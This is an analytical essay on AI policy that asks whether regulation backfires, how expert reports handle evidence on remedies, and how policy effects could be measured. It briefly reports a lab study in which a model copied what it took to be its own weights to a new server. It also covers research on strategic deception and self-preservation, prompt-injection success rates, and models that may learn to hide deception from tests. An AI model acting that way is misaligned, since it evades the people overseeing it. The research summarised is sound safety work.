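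In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Alexander's reasoning itself. He compares it with the openly nationalist case for an American lead, because both say we should build dangerous AI first on the grounds that "we are the good guys". Any developer can say that about itself, so showing that a pause would backfire requires evidence that the leading companies are actually safer than those behind them, such as what they have done when caution went against their interests.

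Belrose would oppose even a pause that every country joined, because she thinks the institutions enforcing it would make permanent global tyranny too likely. A common reply is that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global dictatorship. This reply is fairly convincing for a pause of a few years, when inspectors would mainly have to watch large data centres. It is less convincing for a pause of several decades, because inspectors would have to watch many more people as chips became cheaper and smaller.

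### Did chip controls strengthen Chinese AI?

American limits on chip sales to China, for example, gave a restricted rival reason to build substitutes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described its 2024 model, V2, as economical and efficient. But DeepSeek's head sees the controls as a barrier, and because efficient training saves money for any developer, the company might have developed the same methods without them.

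The estimates of China's computing power in the previous section allow a rough test of whether scarcity could have cancelled the effect of the controls. If the controls kept out 24% of the chips that China would otherwise have had, scarcity would have had to make its developers 32% more efficient to make up for the loss, since 1/0.76 is 1.32. If the controls kept out 62%, scarcity would have had to make them 2.6 times as efficient. Improvements that would have happened anyway don't count. A 32% gain is easy to believe, but a 2.6-fold gain is a lot to attribute to scarcity alone. The gain that Z.AI reports for GLM-5.4 would be enough in either case if scarcity had caused all of it, but nobody has shown that it did.

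The controls could still have raised the total risk, even while slowing China. DeepSeek published its methods, so developers in other countries could copy them. If scarcity led to discoveries that everyone then used, AI may have advanced faster worldwide.

The evidence on domestic chips is also mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a CSIS report on two Chinese responses to the controls, "design-out", which replaces American technology, and "design-around", which avoids the restrictions. According to the report, both could make the controls less effective in the long run. But the controls would backfire only if China ended up with more computing power than it would have had without them. China made domestic chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the controls, so the controls can't explain all of its investment. Few notable Chinese models had used domestic chips by 2025. Another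 CSIS study found no harm to innovation at 30 firms, which helps show whether the controls hurt the chip industry but is little evidence of whether they stimulated China's developers.

Substitutes might increase the danger even if they are worse than American chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists possible side effects of the controls as open questions, including the loss of influence over what goes into China's chips. If the United States later wanted every advanced chip to contain a device for verifying a treaty, it could require this of Nvidia but not of Huawei. The same list includes pushing away allies. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a recent example, when export controls spread from chips to models and a letter required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person. Restrictions like that give friendly governments a reason to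 want their own models, and any agreement would then need to include more developers.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the chip controls may also have led Chinese owners to disclose less about their supercomputers, especially any that contained smuggled chips. China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. However, the study attributes this earlier loss of information to US actions that had followed Chinese announcements, and its own data consistently covered 10–20% of China's computing power. So this isn't strong evidence that the chip controls made China harder to monitor.

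### Is over-regulation a small danger?

Katja Grace wrote in November 2026 that the stakes of over-regulation are "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She argues that mistaken regulation will very often just slow AI down by accident, which she considers an equally small harm. She also thinks people would restart AI development after a halt. She compares people who fear it would never resume to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

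Two earlier halts in research lend some support to Grace's view that AI development could restart after a pause. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on certain genetic experiments within about a year. In 2014, the US government paused funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous, and it ended the pause three years later. But neither halt was a response to a risk as large as the one Grace fears from AI, so AI development might be harder to restart.

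Her argument is a good answer to objections about cost, at least for people who think the risk is high. Suppose L is 10,000, the risk is 10% and a rule removes a tenth of it. The rule is worth 100, so it is still worth having if poor drafting doubles its cost from 20 to 40. But someone who puts the risk at 0.1% values the same rule at 1 and should reject both versions. So whether the cost of over-regulation is minuscule depends partly on the size of the risk, which people dispute.

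The objection that a measure might shift work to more dangerous developers still applies to Grace's argument. A rule that slows only the most careful company doesn't necessarily slow AI, and if it shifts work to worse developers, it would increase the risk of the catastrophe she wants to prevent. Grace could reply that such mistakes are rare, since she claims only that mistaken rules will "very often" slow things down. Suppose a mistaken rule that slows everyone removes 10% of the risk, while one that shifts work to worse developers adds 20%. Mistaken rules would then reduce the risk on average as long as fewer than a third of them shifted work. If half of them did, they would raise the risk by 5% on average. Grace's case is therefore stronger for rules that cover every developer near the frontier than for rules that bind only the most careful.

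### Telling a possible backfire from a probable one

Ways for a law to go wrong are easy to imagine. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* consists of very short stories, some deliberately incompatible with one another, and predicts that more than one of the underlying processes would occur if heavy regulation passed. Each story needs several things to happen. For a law to backfire by driving developers abroad, they must leave, their new host must be much laxer, their old government must be unable to stop them, and they must keep up with the frontier. If each has an independent 60% chance, the chance of all four is about 13%. The benefits of a law also depend on several steps, so a supporter should do the same calculation for those.

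The table shows what would help to decide whether each of six processes is raising the risk.

| Possible process | Evidence that it is raising the risk | Evidence that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Work moves to less careful developers | Developers that leave test their models less than before and keep up with the frontier | They test as much as before, or fall behind |
| Progress jumps after a pause | The largest training runs return to their old trend within months | They resume their old growth from a lower level |
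| Rivals build substitutes | Restricted developers gain more computing power and efficiency than similar unrestricted ones | They remain behind similar unrestricted ones |
| A weak rule creates false assurance | Buyers drop their own checks once a model passes an audit | Buyers keep their checks |
| Early rules entrench bad practice | Regulators keep using a test after better ones expose its failures | Regulators replace the test |
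| Officials use safety powers to gain control | Critics lose licences although their models pass the tests | Refusals follow the test results |

A government could collect most of this evidence while a measure was in force, and change or end it if necessary. The exception is a jump in capabilities after a pause, which nobody would see until the pause had ended. A government that feared such a jump could raise the limit on training runs in small steps and stop if capabilities rose faster than expected.

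## Do expert reports neglect evidence on whether measures work?

Few legislators have time to read studies of chip smuggling or of novices working in a laboratory with a chatbot. They are more likely to rely on reports that expert panels write for governments. One complaint about these reports is that they explain at length how dangerous AI may be but give little evidence about whether any remedy works. If that is true, they help a legislator estimate p, the risk, but give her little help in estimating e, the effect of the law she is considering.

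The complaint is about half right. The main reports discuss measures at length and acknowledge that nobody knows how well most of them work. But they describe far more measures than they evaluate, and they leave out some evidence that was available.

### What fifty pages on risk management contain

The best known of these documents is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February. The series grew out of a 2023 summit of governments in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but one of its three central questions is which approaches to managing risk exist and how effective they are.

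The report's chapter on risks fills 52 pages (44 to 95) and its chapter on risk management fills 50 (96 to 145), so judged by length, the report doesn't neglect remedies. The table shows what those 50 pages cover.

| Subject | Number covered | Information about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Practices for finding, assessing, reducing and governing risks, such as audits and bug bounties | 37 | Examples of use, but no measured effect |
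| Technical safeguards, such as filters and watermarks | 17 | Ratings in words, from "very effective" to "may be unreliable" |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | 12 | Effectiveness uncertain |
| New legal requirements, in the EU, South Korea and California | 3 | Too early to assess in detail |
| Treaties limiting AI development | 0 | None |

The chapter contains only about three measured effects, all for technical safeguards. One concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the previous year's report, gives developers' figures for how often attackers succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rate fell over that period, but attackers still succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent,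 that would mean about a 7% chance of success per attempt and a 97% chance within 50 attempts. So it is hard to tell even from this result how much harm the safeguards prevent.

The other two results concern models that anyone can download. Removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing malicious retraining than defences added later, though it may also remove some of the model's useful skills. OpenAI reported that its gpt-oss models stayed below its thresholds for high capability even after deliberate retraining for harm, but the company had an obvious interest in that result. A separate example is Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that looks for software flaws and reportedly stopped an attack in 2025, but a single success doesn't show how often the agent works.

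A legislator can therefore learn something from the chapter about r, the tractability of a few safeguards on 2025 models. She learns much less about k, because the chapter finds that outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks are still limited. It discusses backfire mostly as a possibility. For instance, it warns that companies may move to escape strict rules and that AI tools built for defence may help attackers, but it doesn't estimate how often either happens.

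Even on laws, the chapter mostly lists what developers must do. It likewise lists benefits of international coordination, such as preventing a race to the laxest country, and drawbacks, such as slow negotiations and fewer chances to experiment with different rules. The reason given for not assessing the new laws was fair in February, when California's had been in force for about a month. It will be less convincing in the next edition, because by then anyone will be able to check whether developers published the plans the law requires.

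### Disagreement about danger and disagreement about remedies

The section on loss of control shows that a report can usefully explain a dispute among experts. Some experts believe that AI systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. Others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differing views on what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

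The report then describes what researchers have observed about seven relevant abilities, such as deception and self-replication. In one laboratory study, a model copied what the testers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. In other tests, models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The report concluded that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. A reader can tell from these eight pages which new findings should raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

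The section's three paragraphs on mitigations, by contrast, list lines of research, such as using one AI system to oversee another, without setting out who expects them to work and why. The conclusion says that contributors disagree about whether current safeguards will be adequate, but it doesn't break that disagreement into parts. The report does mention a debate over two techniques, interpretability (examining a model's internal workings) and mathematical proofs of safety. A breakdown of the disagreement over a licensing law would separate people who doubt that tests can find a hidden fault from people who expect developers to move abroad, since the two groups would need different evidence to change their minds.

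Still, the report doesn't favour p over e by putting a number on the danger. It gives no probability of losing control and notes only that expert opinion "varies greatly". Its forecasts are mainly about capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute helped produce some of them, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, supplied four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The chapter on risk management has no forecasts or scenarios that compare the future with and without a particular measure. Such forecasts were possible, because Williams and colleagues had already asked experts how much two safeguards would reduce the risk of an epidemic.

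### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" when AI develops faster than evidence about it. Acting too early risks "entrenching ineffective interventions", or even harmful ones, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Waiting is dangerous because we lack evidence about p, which may be high, while acting early is dangerous because we lack evidence about e, which may be low or negative. Learning more about p doesn't resolve the uncertainty about e. In the earlier licensing example, the law's effect was 0.13 or −0.02, depending on backfire. Even a legislator who knew that the risk was exactly 10% couldn't tell whether she was voting for a net benefit of 110 or a net loss of 40.

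Yet the summary proposes to ease the dilemma by setting out "what is known about AI risks as concretely as possible". That sentence supports the complaint better than any page count, because it answers a problem that is partly about remedies with evidence about risks. The chapter on risk management is more careful and says that evidence about mitigation strategies is slow to emerge too.

Waiting also produces evidence about the risk more readily than evidence about whether a law would reduce it. Researchers will keep testing models and accidents will keep happening whether or not a government acts, but most evidence about a law's effect appears only after the law passes. A government that waits for proof that licensing works may therefore wait indefinitely, unless another country tries it first.

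### Rules that don't measure their own results

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a panel of 40 scientists, identifies a similar gap. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025 to assess AI regularly, and the panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

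The panel found over 40 types of governance instrument, including binding laws, technical standards and companies' codes of ethics. It concluded that they are fragmented, concentrated in companies and "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Some have no means of measurement, and others measure only inputs. For example, a rule might count the safety tests a company ran but not the accidents those tests prevented. The panel warned that governance without effective measurement could become merely symbolic.

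This finding helps explain why expert reports contain so little evidence about effects. If the people who write a rule don't arrange for anyone to collect data on its results, a later panel will have nothing to summarise. The shortage therefore results partly from a choice made when the rule was written, and future rules could avoid it.

The panel also listed seven areas in which it couldn't yet draw confident conclusions. One was the effectiveness of governance instruments, for which the evidence "remains thin". Others were the danger that AI will help people to cause a pandemic and the effect of AI on jobs, so the panel's uncertainty wasn't limited to remedies.

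The panel was less cautious about what governments should do. In the section on governance, it wrote that a balanced approach would combine binding laws with voluntary mechanisms, and it called a platform based at the UN "one promising option" for continuous dialogue between developers, governments and scientists. The panel's mandate rules out prescribing policies, yet it came close to recommending these two, and it offered no evidence there that either would reduce any harm. Legislators would have learned more from an assessment of whether the measures work, without a recommendation.

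Bengio and colleagues devoted their November 2025 supplement entirely to safeguards and risk management. They concluded that the overall effectiveness of current measures "remains uncertain", for several reasons. Developers change their models so quickly that safeguards are difficult to test under realistic conditions. Researchers have few shared ways of measuring how well a safeguard performs. Most government frameworks for general-purpose AI also dated from 2025, so there had been little time to see results.

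Companies often don't check whether their measures work either. The supplement describes an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their risk management under a scheme run by the G7 group of rich democracies. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. Other research found that even leading companies often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Such a company could truthfully report that it filters dangerous requests without knowing how many get through.

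Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about remedies in the *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from a meeting in May. They write that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, they consider the science fairly mature and adoption one of the main obstacles. In other words, for some harms r is already high and k is low. If that is right, a legislator should put more effort into making companies use the tools they have than into funding new ones.

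A judgment like this would help her, but the summary doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how anyone decided they were preventable. Hindsight can make prevention look easier than it was. The agenda does call for studies that would provide firmer evidence, including real-world trials in which AI systems are released gradually, like a new medicine, to measure how they affect users' mental health.

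These documents are not fully independent of one another. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee for the Singapore agenda. The UN panel also cites the safety report when it describes the evidence dilemma and when it calls current governance insufficient. Their agreement that evidence is scarce therefore shouldn't count as separate findings, although the UN panel used a different source to show that the effects of instruments are rarely measured.

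### Lists of remedies and grades for risks

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* gathers 831 entries on proposed measures from 13 documents, including 26 from the first International AI Safety Report. Each entry has an identification number, a name and usually a description, but no information about whether the measure works.

The catalogue includes only mitigations, which it defines as actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. But its method has no step for checking whether a measure does this, so in practice a measure qualifies if somebody has proposed it for that purpose. Four of the 13 documents, including the first safety report, don't link their measures to particular risks. Nobody can assess how much a measure reduces a risk until someone has specified the risk.

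The catalogue took 28 entries from the 2024 survey in which Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts whether each measure would work, but it left out the experts' ratings. Those ratings had serious weaknesses, but they were still some evidence of effectiveness. The catalogue was meant to provide a common vocabulary, though, because people use terms such as "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) for quite different activities. Without such a vocabulary, a study showing that red teaming works at one company might be no evidence that it works at another that uses the same term.

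*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence for one of the risks more carefully. It examines 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of its authors independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

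The paper rates loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies it reviewed did well on whether the findings would hold in the real world. Only one was sound enough to support a firmer judgment about any property of the models, and it was evidence against their having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. Half of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. But the studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and newer models might give different results.

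The evidence for this danger is also graded as weak, largely because it too comes mostly from artificial tests. That undercuts the version of the complaint in which expert panels gathered solid proof of the danger but ignored the remedies.

The same method would work for remedies. A reviewer could ask the same three questions about Moonshot's hacking test, for example. None of the reports discussed here grades safeguards this way. The safety report's verbal ratings come closest, but they don't distinguish a safeguard that failed a good test from one that has never been given one.

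Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence does not justify inaction, since a loss of control might be irreversible. This is a good argument for their main recommendation, investing in better evaluations, because research is unlikely to make things worse. It is a weaker argument for a restrictive law, because the evidence for the law may also be weak, and a legislator who takes poorly supported dangers seriously must also consider that the law might backfire.

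### Why is there so little evidence about effects?

The shortage has three possible explanations. The evidence may not exist, the authors may have left it out, or their mandates may have discouraged them from judging policies.

The reports mostly support the explanation that the evidence doesn't exist. The laws are new, companies keep information to themselves, and few organisations collect data on outcomes. This explanation must be largely right for catastrophes, since nobody has observed a law preventing one. One passage in the safety report also suggests that it includes evidence about policies when there is some. Its section on jobs says that people often propose retraining for workers displaced by AI, and that studies of its effectiveness "show mixed results". Those studies exist because governments have run retraining schemes for decades.

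But that can't explain why the safety report's chapter on risk management doesn't discuss American chip controls. The report covers research published before December 2025, and by then three years of these controls had produced a good deal of evidence about loopholes, smuggling and weak enforcement. The controls may have seemed out of place because their stated purpose is national security and the chapter is mainly about how developers manage risk. But they are the largest attempt so far to limit who can build advanced AI, and anyone planning a treaty would want to know how well they have worked.

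The reports also summarise some evidence too briefly for it to be of much use. The safety report covers a study of voluntary commitments in one sentence about "uneven fulfilment", without figures. The November 2025 supplement adds that companies did best at measures such as watermarking and worst at protecting their models' weights. That matches the averages that Wang and colleagues found, but the supplement leaves out that half the companies were automatically scored as passing on watermarking. A legislator who read only the supplement would overestimate how well the companies had kept this promise.

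Similarly, the safety report lists screening orders of synthetic DNA as a way to resist biological attacks, but its chapter on remedies gives no estimate of the effect, although the forecasts by Williams and colleagues were available. Each of these omissions is defensible, because fifty pages can't cover everything and a forecast is not a measurement. But together they would leave a reader thinking that even less is known about remedies than is the case.

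The mandates are the weakest of the three explanations, at least if the claim is that they forbid assessments. A ban on recommending policies leaves authors free to report whether a policy works. Bengio and colleagues do this for rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, pointing out that newer ways of improving models may make such thresholds less effective. They even advise developers directly, writing that those who publish a model's weights "should not release models without evaluating risks".

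Even better evidence comes from the UN panel, since one of its planned briefs is on AI governance instruments "and the evaluation of their effectiveness". That brief falls under the same mandate as the panel's first report, so the mandate can't have ruled the subject out of that report.

A mandate could still influence authors more subtly, because describing what companies do is safer than grading a law passed by a government that nominated one of their advisers. That could explain the safety report's focus on developers' practices, but a simpler explanation is that there were more practices than laws to write about in 2025. The documents don't show which explanation is right. On the available evidence, most of the shortage comes from research that nobody has done, and a smaller part from what the authors chose to include.

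### Would judging measures politicize the reports?

There is a serious case for leaving such judgments out of expert reports. The advisers to the safety report include nominees from China, the European Union and Saudi Arabia, and the UN panel has American, Chinese and Russian members. If the next safety report concluded that the EU's binding rules worked better than voluntary promises, governments that prefer promises might dismiss the entire report, including its evidence about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which they need whatever their politics. The UN panel hopes that its scientific character will make its findings "resilient to political cycles", and a new government can keep using a report that doesn't judge the previous government's laws.

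Thin evidence makes this worse. A panel could cite ten good studies showing that a law worked, but if it had only one weak study, its verdict would depend mostly on its own judgment, and critics would have good reason to suspect that the members' politics had influenced it. A premature verdict could also entrench an ineffective measure, a risk described in the evidence dilemma.

But a panel can report facts about a measure and leave the decision to governments. It might find that 60% of developers complied with a rule and that the rule delayed new models by two months. Governments could then decide whether the rule was worth the delay, based on how much their countries value growth, safety and the freedom to innovate.

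Estimates of the danger are political too, as the dispute over slowing down showed. If controversy were a good reason to leave a topic out, the reports would have to drop loss of control as well. Instead, the safety report describes what each side believes and what the experiments have found. It could cover a dispute about licensing the same way, without taking a side.

Leaving out evidence about effects can also influence policy. The safety report lists its 37 practices alphabetically within each group, so a legislator can't tell from the order which are likely to matter most. She may conclude that they are all worth having, or choose the cheapest. The belief that all the practices are worthwhile benefits companies that already follow many of them, because these companies can point to a long list without showing that any practice on it prevents harm.

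The worry about politics is most convincing for ranking the laws of named countries. A body that depends on those countries' cooperation has a lot to lose by publishing such a ranking, and independent researchers could produce it instead. The worry is less convincing for assessing types of measure, such as compulsory incident reporting or audits during training, which governments with very different politics might adopt. The UN panel will have to decide how much of this to assess in its brief on governance instruments.

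## How could anyone find out whether an AI policy works?

When the UN panel writes its brief on governance instruments, it won't be able to judge them by whether a catastrophe has happened. Catastrophes are so rare that even a very good measure could have almost no observable effect on their number for decades.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1.5% a year and a law halves it to 0.75%. The chance of getting through twenty years without a catastrophe is:

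- without the law, 0.985²⁰ = 74%
- with the law, 0.9925²⁰ = 86%

Twenty years without a catastrophe are therefore only 0.86/0.74 = 1.16 times as likely if the law works as if it does nothing. A legislator who started with even odds that the law works should raise her estimate to 54% after those twenty years. To reach 95%, she would need about 390 years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would be somewhat stronger evidence, because it is twice as likely in any given year if the law does nothing. But it would only lower her estimate from 50% to 33%, and it would come too late to be useful.

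The calculation also assumes that the risk and the law's effect stay the same for twenty years, which is hard to believe when the technology changes within months. Common harms are much easier to study. If criminals commit 1,000 AI-assisted frauds a year and a law halves the number, the police should notice within months.

Environmental regulators have a similar problem, since a cancer may appear decades after someone breathes in a chemical. *The Design of Risk Assessments*, a chapter in a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, says regulators get "little or no short-term feedback" on whether a decision worked. Anyone who wants to evaluate an AI policy sooner has to study something other than the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

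### Surrogate outcomes

A surrogate outcome is something measurable that stands in for the harm. To use one, a regulator writes down the steps by which a policy is supposed to prevent the harm. She picks one step, measures it before and after the policy takes effect, and estimates how much the harm changes when that step does. For a rule on protecting model weights, she could hire hackers to try to steal them. If their success rate falls from 60% to 20%, security has improved. How much this reduces the harm depends on whether real thieves are as skilled as the hired hackers, and whether they could get an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

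The main flaw of surrogates is that they can improve while the outcome gets worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. But in a trial of two of these drugs, 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. Similarly, a developer could train a model until tests no longer detected deception. The model might have become honest, or it might have become better at hiding its deception, in which case the test score would improve while the danger grew.

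Scores for policy documents are even further removed from the harm. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) rates the official policies of seven countries and the EU, including whether the responsible institutions have the means to carry them out. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a bill emphasises each of five goals, such as national security or civil rights. Both teams make clear that they don't assess whether policies work. A legislator could learn from their scores that a bill gives nobody the job of enforcing it, but a country could score well for a rule that every developer evades.

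### When one jurisdiction acts first

If one place adopts a law and similar places don't, researchers can compare what happens in each, as they did with Italy's ban on ChatGPT. American election laws offer a larger natural experiment. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws that prohibit deceptive AI-generated content in elections or require people to label it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) covers 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. The researchers collected text and images from campaign websites, X accounts and emails, and used detection tools to estimate how much was AI-generated.

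Overall, candidates in states with such laws didn't produce measurably less AI content than candidates elsewhere. They used modestly less in federal races, but not in state or municipal races.

This doesn't show that the laws failed. Nearly all of them cover only "materially deceptive" content, whereas Gueorguieva and colleagues counted all the AI content they could detect, including harmless policy statements that a candidate had drafted with a chatbot. Most of the laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, but the posts on X went back five months. The study also covered only text and images, so it couldn't have detected a drop in fake videos of candidates. States may also have passed laws because AI content was already spreading there, which would hide any reduction the laws caused.

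For catastrophic risks, the main flaw in comparing places with and without a law is that the law's effects cross borders. If California makes a developer test its models more carefully, people in Texas get the safer models too. Comparing the two states would then show no difference, however well the law worked.

Governments could avoid some of these problems by planning an experiment in advance. Inspectors could choose at random which data centres to visit without warning in the first year, then check every data centre for undeclared chips a year later. With 200 data centres, that could show whether surprise visits improve compliance. This kind of experiment would work badly for frontier developers, because there are so few of them that one unusual company could determine the result.

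### Counting incidents

A government can also require developers to report accidents and near misses, such as the swarm attack that helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. An agency would define what counts as an incident, divide the number of reports by how much people use AI, and see whether the rate falls after a new safety rule.

A reporting law changes how many incidents developers report as well as how many happen, so the number of reports can be a misleading measure of whether the law works. Suppose there are 100 incidents in a year and developers report 20% of them, so the agency receives 20 reports. A new law halves the number of incidents to 50 but raises the share reported to 80%, so the agency now receives 40 reports. The law has worked, but the danger appears to have doubled.

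Investigators can partly correct for unreported incidents by looking for incidents themselves. If they find 50 and developers had reported 10 of those, the reporting rate is about 20%. That estimate is too high if the incidents investigators find are also the hardest for companies to hide. Even an accurate count of incidents is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe unless the same faults cause both. For example, a fall in the number of chatbots that leak customers' addresses is hardly evidence that people are less likely to lose control of AI.

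### Forecasts with and without a policy

Forecasters can estimate the effect of a policy before anyone adopts it. The organiser of the forecast specifies the policy, the date and the outcome, then asks for the probability of catastrophe if governments adopt the policy and the probability if they don't.

The gap between the two answers isn't the policy's effect, because the two worlds differ in other ways too, as they did in the earlier forecasts about an international pause. The gap can even make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose governments would pause AI development only after a disaster had shown how dangerous AI was, and even then only half the time. Suppose also that a pause would halve the risk of a later catastrophe.

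| What happens first | Probability | Risk of a later catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster, then a pause | 10% | 20% |
| A disaster but no pause | 10% | 40% |
| No disaster and no pause | 80% | 5% |

A forecaster who knew all these numbers would put the risk at 20% if there is a pause and (0.10 × 40% + 0.80 × 5%)/0.90 = 8.9% if there isn't. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes a pause seem to more than double the risk, because a pause happens only in the worlds that were already dangerous. Calculating the effect e from these forecasts would give −1.25 instead of 0.5.

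One solution is to ask forecasters to compare a pause with no pause under the same circumstances. If they assume a disaster in both cases, they will answer 20% with a pause and 40% without one, which gives the correct effect of the pause. Another solution is to ask them to imagine that a bill passes or fails by a single vote, so that little else differs between the two worlds.

Even the answers to better questions are hard to check. The bill either passes or fails, so organisers can score only one of the two forecasts, and if the outcome is a catastrophe by 2100, they can't score that one soon. They could add questions about the next two years, such as how many developers will publish their test results with and without the law. Forecasters who do well on these have at least shown that they understand how companies respond to rules.

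### Simulating a policy with language models

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare far more policies than any panel of people could. They started with short stories, set about five years in the future, in which AI causes political manipulation, unemployment or sensational news. Members of the public had suggested ways to prevent each harm, including 31 for political manipulation, such as having schools teach digital literacy. Those 31 measures can be combined in more than 2 billion ways.

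A model rewrites each story as if a chosen combination were in force. Another model, adjusted to match ratings by members of the public, scores how severe the harm is in each version and how many people it affects. The total score for a combination is:

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the fall in harm between the two versions, C is the cost as judged by the researchers, and D is how much the public wants the measures. The policymaker chooses the weights α, β and γ. A search program keeps the best combinations of measures, varies them and repeats the process. With equal weights, it selected only a few low-cost, popular measures, but it selected many more when reducing harm had the most weight.

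This is a quick way to narrow down a long list, but the value of M comes from a story. A model that can identify a measure's purpose will probably write a story in which the measure succeeds, while real companies may ignore it or find a way around it. The researchers discarded implausible stories, but these were fewer than 0.1% of the total, so removing them did little to correct any such optimism. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they measure "perceived harm mitigation, not actual harm mitigation", and they want policymakers to evaluate the promising options by other means.

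Simulations may be more useful for finding faults. A government could ask models to play chip smugglers or developers looking for loopholes in a draft law. Lawyers could then check each loophole against the text, even if the simulation was unrealistic.

### Environmental regulation: starting with the remedies

When experts study a danger before they turn to remedies, the study can take decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency had been assessing trichloroethylene, a solvent linked to cancer, since the 1980s and didn't expect to finish until 2010. The summary of a National Academies Press report on the agency's methods describes the agency's whole assessment process as "bogged down".

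That report, the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008), proposed that officials first ask what they could do about a harm, rather than how likely and how serious it is. Scientists would then estimate the risk if nobody acts, how much each option would reduce it, and whether any option would increase another risk. If the results weren't enough to tell the options apart, the scientists would have to plan the assessment again. The Council also thought that a timely estimate is sometimes more important than a precise one.

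Adam Finkel, who served on the committee, calls this approach solution-focused risk assessment. A traditional assessor might ask how much of five chemicals to allow in plastic water bottles, whereas Finkel would ask how to provide people with cold drinking water. The broader question also helps assessors notice bad substitutes. After regulators restricted the solvent methylene chloride in 1997, manufacturers promoted 1-bromopropane, which was unregulated and turned out to damage nerves. *Channeling Synthetic Biology Through "Solution-Focused Risk Assessment"* (Finkel 2014) describes applying the method to six cases in synthetic biology, which is an emerging technology like AI.

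A panel on AI that worked this way would begin by asking how to stop people from making biological weapons, rather than how likely a chatbot is to help someone make one. It would compare restrictions on models with DNA screening and faster vaccines.

Practice at the agency changed less than the committee wanted. EPA's *Framework for Human Health Risk Assessment to Inform Decision Making* (2014) adopted the advice to plan each assessment around a decision, but it didn't replace any existing guidance. In EPA's *Expert Panel Comments*, one outside reviewer called a draft of the framework among the agency's best documents in a long time. Another complained that it paid "almost no attention to decision making", and a third asked what was new in it. A fourth feared that the committee's advice, taken too far, could replace paralysis by analysis with "paralysis through over-planning". The agency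 replied that its decisions were too varied to prescribe specific practices.

The Center for Progressive Reform objected in *EPA's New Framework for Human Health Risk Assessment* that political officials can steer the results if they help decide what scientists study. The EPA's draft framework advised scientists to talk early with economists about which health effects they could put a price on, and the Center worried that scientists would then ignore the others. A government could similarly steer an AI panel by asking it to compare only the measures the government already favoured.

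There is also little evidence that the approach leads to better decisions. A European project on water pollution adopted it, but *An expanded conceptual framework for solution-focused management of chemical pollution* (2017) found few publications that showed it was useful in practice.

Part of the method depends on data that don't exist for AI. Toxicologists can often estimate how many illnesses a lower dose of a chemical would prevent, but nobody can similarly estimate how much a smaller training run would reduce the chance of losing control of an AI. The method also separates scientists from officials. AI developers often assess their own models and then decide whether to release them, so commercial interests can influence both steps.

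### Climate science: a separate report on mitigation

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has three working groups. One covers the physical science, another the effects of warming and ways to adapt, and the third mitigation, which means cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air. The panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

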